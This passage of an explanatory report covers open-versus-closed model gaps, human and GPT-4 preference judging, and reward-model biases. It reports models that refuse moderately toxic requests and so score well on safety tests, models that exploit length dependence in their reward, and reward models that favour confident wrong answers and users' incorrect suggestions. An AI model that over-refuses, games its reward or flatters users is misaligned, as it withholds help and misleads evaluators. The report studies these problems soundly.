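By this time the group had compared many datasets and training methods on largely the same benchmarks. Developers who keep whichever recipe scores highest may end up with one that suits those tests but does less well elsewhere, even if no test question enters the training data.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which used Meta's Llama 3.1 as its base, split its evaluation suite into development tests and unseen tests. The team used the development tests to choose between recipes and kept the unseen ones to check whether the gains carried over to new tasks in the same skills. They also released a toolkit for removing training data that overlaps with benchmarks. Outsiders can check the Tülu 3 training data for test questions, which they couldn't do for ChatGPT in 2023.

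The choice of tests can change the measured gap considerably. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by roughly 4–6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers of open models may have tuned more heavily for public tests, or the private benchmarks may cover skills at which open models are weaker.

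When open models caught up with the old ChatGPT depends on the measure. Tülu 2 came close in 2023 on the Tülu evaluations. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, using its own average of four benchmarks, found that open models didn't close the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, when Meta released its 405B Llama 3.1 model.

### The gap in late 2026

Researchers now compare open models with much stronger closed ones and often express the gap as time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

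On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

Unlike Vicuna's 92%, a lag in days wouldn't change if the scale were stretched or compressed, but it does depend on release dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day while no stronger open model appeared. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

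The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap on its own index of general capability, averaging four months since January 2026. The lag was longer in cybersecurity. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older models and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

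Companies with large budgets pretrained these open-weight models themselves. The 2023 claims were about whether a small team could match ChatGPT for less money by tuning an existing base model on public data. LMSYS put the cost of training Vicuna-13B at around $300.

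## What can preference scores show about a model's alignment?

A preference score shows which model's answers people, or a judge standing in for them, tend to prefer. If alignment means doing what people want without causing harm, the score measures only part of it. Raters can miss errors, and those in the Tülu study were not asked about harm.

### What the human raters preferred

Wang and colleagues recruited 18 raters, all researchers at the Allen Institute or students at the University of Washington. The raters compared pairs of responses to the 332 instructions in the Self-Instruct and Vicuna test sets. In each pair, one response came from the 65B Tülu model and the other from ChatGPT, the 7B Tülu model, or the 65B LLaMA model trained on the Human mixture.

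The raters saw the two responses in random order, without the models' names, and could use Google to check the responses. They first decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning that it answered the request, had no significant errors and wasn't repetitive. Then they chose the more helpful one, or called a tie.

| Model | Acceptable (%) | Raters preferred it to Tülu 65B (%) | Raters preferred Tülu 65B (%) | GPT-4 win rate (%) | Mean of five benchmarks |
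|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.1 | 39.2 | 27.7 | 83.6 | 70.1 |
| Tülu 65B | 79.8 | – | – | 61.8 | 55.7 |
| Human mixture 65B | 72.3 | 20.1 | 50.0 | 43.4 | 55.6 |
| Tülu 7B | 68.7 | 22.8 | 45.2 | 48.6 | 36.2 |

To measure agreement, the team had two people rate each of 119 examples. The two raters agreed on whether a response was acceptable 84% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because roughly 80% of the responses were acceptable, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree 68% of the time. Agreement on preference was 0.72, counting cases where only one rater called a tie as half an agreement. None of the 119 examples involved the Human-mixture model.

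In the last two rows of the table, GPT-4 gave Tülu 7B the higher win rate, but the raters accepted more of the Human-mixture model's responses. Wang and colleagues took this as further evidence that pairwise comparisons can hide a model's deficiencies.

The reversal is weak evidence because the gap in acceptability is 3.6 points, or 12 responses out of 332, and its standard error is about 3.5 points if the two sets of ratings are independent. Both models answered the same prompts, which could make the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to make the gap significant. A gap of 12 is significant at the usual 5% level only if the verdicts on the two models differ on no more than about 37 prompts. At the measured rate of agreement, two raters would disagree on about 53 prompts even if they rated identical responses.

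The benchmark results are a better reason to distrust GPT-4's ranking of these two models. The Human-mixture model solved 60.0% of the math problems, while Tülu 7B solved 25.0%.

However, people may share some of GPT-4's preferences. Tülu 65B and the Human-mixture model are the same size and have almost the same benchmark mean, yet the raters preferred Tülu by 50.0% to 20.1%. GPT-4 also rated Tülu much higher. The raters and GPT-4 may both have favored the longer, chattier style that Tülu learned from ShareGPT. But the raters also found more of Tülu's responses acceptable, by 7.5 points, which is over two standard errors, so they probably preferred Tülu partly because its answers were better in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

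These results help explain an apparent contradiction between the paper's abstract and its results section. According to the abstract, human preferences, like the judge's, fail to reflect differences in capability that the benchmarks expose. Yet the human evaluation is described in the results section as largely agreeing with the benchmarks and the judge. The three mostly agree on the order of the models, with ChatGPT above Tülu 65B and Tülu 65B above Tülu 7B on every measure. But the abstract is right that human preferences don't reflect the size of some gaps. Raters judged Tülu 65B at least as good as ChatGPT on 60.8% of the prompts, although it scored 49.4 on programming and ChatGPT scored 88.4.

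The human raters did not evaluate the 13B models for which GPT-4's judgments and the benchmark scores differed most, such as those trained on CoT and ShareGPT, so it is unknown whether people would have agreed with GPT-4 about them.

### A safe score can come from refusing

In the October version of the paper, the team also tested the models for toxic and false statements. For ToxiGen, a toxicity test also used on Tülu 2, they gave the models 500 prompts about each of 14 groups of people and had a classifier label each response as toxic or not.

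On ToxiGen, the untuned 13B LLaMA model produced toxic text 82.6% of the time. Training reduced this to 2.5% with ShareGPT, 1.2% with GPT4-Alpaca, and 0.1% with the full Human+GPT mixture. ChatGPT produced toxic text 27.7% of the time and GPT-4 10.6%. Wang and colleagues suspected that their models had learned to refuse anything moderately toxic, while OpenAI's models balanced refusals with helpfulness. They didn't report how often the models refused. ToxiGen scores a refusal the same as a civil, useful answer, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect 0%.

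The paper's claim that GPT-sourced data in general makes models less toxic than GPT is too broad. 13B models produced toxic text 41.2% of the time after training on Baize, 58.1% on Alpaca and 92.0% on Code-Alpaca, compared with 5.2% on the human-written Open Assistant 1. The base model matters too. The 7B LLaMA-2 model trained on the Human+GPT mixture produced toxic text 39.9% of the time, more often than ChatGPT.

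Across the fourteen tuned 13B models, GPT-4's win rate correlates more strongly with the safety scores than with the benchmarks. The correlation is about −0.84 with toxicity and 0.86 with the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for falsehoods, compared with 0.42 for the benchmark mean. (These figures are calculated from the published tables.) Some chat datasets may have taught the models both to write at length and to refuse. That is more likely than GPT-4 checking for safety, since most of AlpacaEval's instructions are ordinary requests. A model with a higher win rate can also be more toxic. The Human-mixture model had a higher win rate than the Alpaca model, 35.0% against 21.9%, but produced toxic text more often, 76.9% of the time against 58.1%.

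TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. One classifier predicts whether each answer is truthful, and another predicts whether it is informative. The main score is the percentage of answers that are both. A refusal contains no false claim, so it can count as truthful, but it isn't informative.

| Tülu model | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
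| 7B | 46.3 | 98.2 | 44.6 |
| 13B | 47.0 | 94.6 | 41.6 |
| 30B | 53.2 | 92.8 | 46.0 |
| 65B | 58.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 |

The truthful share rose by 12 points from the smallest Tülu model to the largest, but the combined score rose by only about 4. Wang and colleagues explained that larger models give more correct facts but also hedge and refuse more often. That explanation fits Tülu but not the Human-mixture models, whose answers were informative about 98% of the time at every size, or the ShareGPT models, which showed no steady trend.

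### Giving the judge a human-written answer

Wang's group later tried to make judges agree with people more often. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the judge a human-written answer to the same instruction. They tested this on 438 instructions in 11 categories. For each instruction, they paired a baseline response from Llama 3.1 405B with responses from four models, choosing two longer than the baseline and two shorter. Four annotators judged each of the 1,752 pairs without seeing the human-written answer.

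With length balanced in this way, the annotators showed no general preference for longer answers. Always picking the longer response matched their choices 43.1% of the time, while always picking the shorter one matched them 53.2% of the time.

The table shows percentage agreement with the majority of three annotators. Open questions ask for facts without providing a text, and closed questions come with a passage that contains the answer.

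| Method | Brainstorming | Open questions | Closed questions | Fact checking | All 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60.0 | 49.1 | 54.8 | 56.3 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 65.3 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with human answer | 62.5 | 55.3 | 73.0 | 64.0 | 67.9 |
| Text similarity to human answer | 48.4 | 60.5 | 68.8 | 71.5 | 62.5 |
| Best method for each category | 65.3 | 60.5 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 69.4 |
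| Another annotator | 62.6 | 59.5 | 71.9 | 71.0 | 67.0 |

On open questions, GPT-4 alone did no better than picking at random (49.5%). The human-written answer helped Llama a lot on closed questions, which usually have one right answer, but hurt it slightly on brainstorming, where many answers are good. HREF therefore uses whichever method worked best in each category, which raised agreement from 66.2% to 69.4%. But Lyu and colleagues chose the methods and measured the gain on the same annotations, so part of the improvement may be luck.

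They then built a benchmark of 4,258 instructions, which they keep private so that developers can't train on them. Its scores for open questions depend on text similarity to a reference, and they look odd. An early open model, gpt4all-13b-snoozy, scored 90.2% on these questions and Mistral Large scored 58.8%, although their overall scores were 9.9% and 47.6% respectively. Scoring by similarity may favor brevity or certain phrasing, much as a judge can favor longer answers.

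Lyu and colleagues also asked the judges to choose directly between models' responses and the human-written ones. All the judges strongly preferred the models' responses, probably because of their style, even though the human-written ones were useful as a reference.

### Human labels or GPT-4's?

Developers also use judges to produce training data. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person or a language model has labeled the better one, and it can then score another model's responses during training. Wang describes a system called HyPER that assigns each pair to either people or GPT-4 for labeling.

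A dataset of $n$ pairs can be divided between human and GPT-4 labels in $2^n$ ways, which is too many to test. Wang's team made about 200 versions of one dataset, each with a different mix of human and GPT-4 labels, and trained a reward model on each version. They scored the models on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

The team then fitted a quadratic regression to predict that score from the number of human-labelled pairs of each type. The types reflect features such as the request's subject and complexity and the similarity of the two responses. For a new dataset, HyPER generates 500 possible mixes and uses the one with the highest predicted score.

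The regression used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by four crowdworkers and by GPT-4. The team also tried the method on three existing datasets, using about 7,000 pairs from each.

| Dataset | RewardBench, all human labels | All GPT-4 labels | Best mix | Human share of best mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 60.4 | 66.5 | 70.6 | 37.4 |
| Helpsteer2 | 72.4 | 65.8 | 79.7 | 69.6 |
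| AlpacaFarm | 55.0 | 60.9 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59.0 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 23.0 |

The mix did best on all four datasets, though only barely on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4's labels beat the human ones on all but Helpsteer2. *Building the Data Foundation for Open and Sustainable AI Development*, a research statement by Wang, reports GPT-4's advantage without mentioning that exception. The dissertation suggests that Helpsteer2's human labels were unusually good because its creators had removed pairs on which annotators disagreed.

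RewardBench's safety section is the part most relevant to alignment, and the better source of labels there depends on the dataset. With Helpsteer2, training a reward model on human labels gave a safety score of 68.0, and training on GPT-4's labels gave 45.2. With Chatbot Arena, the scores were 36.3 for human labels and 69.4 for GPT-4's. A developer can't assume that training on either source will produce a reward model that prefers safe responses.

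In the regression, human labels helped most on requests of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Wang interprets this to mean that easy requests don't need a human label and that people may also struggle with very hard ones.

The gains shrank when the team used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses by Tülu 2 13B to prompts from five tests. With MultiPref, the average score was 48.3 for human labels, 49.4 for GPT-4's and 50.5 for the mix. With Chatbot Arena, the mix scored lowest. The team also trained models directly on the different labels and found only small differences.

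### How a bias passes into training

A judge's bias distorts the ranking of finished models, and it can change the model itself if the judge is used in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains how this happens with length. Long responses are over-represented among the preferred responses in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn to score longer responses higher. A model trained to increase that reward then writes longer answers.

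*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how closely a model can follow such a bias. In one experiment, the reward was the score of a critic, a model that estimates how good a response is. The uncorrected score favoured short responses, and the experiment applied four levels of length correction, from none to full. With no correction, the model's responses became 35.2% shorter during training. As the correction grew stronger, the change became −4.2%, then +12.8%, then +33.6%. Length in itself didn't make answers more correct. The model was exploiting whatever dependence on length remained in its reward, and full correction only reversed the direction of that dependence.

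*One Bias After Another* also tested how reward models respond to hedging and flattery, which bears more directly on alignment. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure." When the user suggested an incorrect answer, the reward models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they could otherwise get right. A model trained on such rewards could learn to sound confident and agree with users' mistakes, though the experiments didn't test this.

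Removing one direction from reward models' internal representations reduced their length and hedging biases without much loss of accuracy. The same technique failed on flattery because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

Correcting for length alone also has risks. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that training a model to raise its reward may shift it to another flaw once developers fix the first. It also cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections for length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

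### Checking answers instead of comparing them

Wang expects human supervision to become too costly as models take on harder tasks, and proposes automated systems that check the models' work. These systems might look up factual claims, run code, test arguments with formal methods, or check whether a response follows complex instructions and safety guidelines. Developers would then train models by rewarding answers that pass and penalizing those that fail. The Tülu 3 paper introduced a version of this called "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards".

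In mathematics, a program can compare the model's answer with a known solution, and a wrong answer fails however long or polite it is. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers still have to decide what to reward besides correctness, such as style or length. For open-ended tasks, many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The reward then depends heavily on the quality of the model doing the checking.

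Rubrics can also bring back the preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria for whether a response contains something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Longer responses to the same prompt tended to meet more of these criteria.
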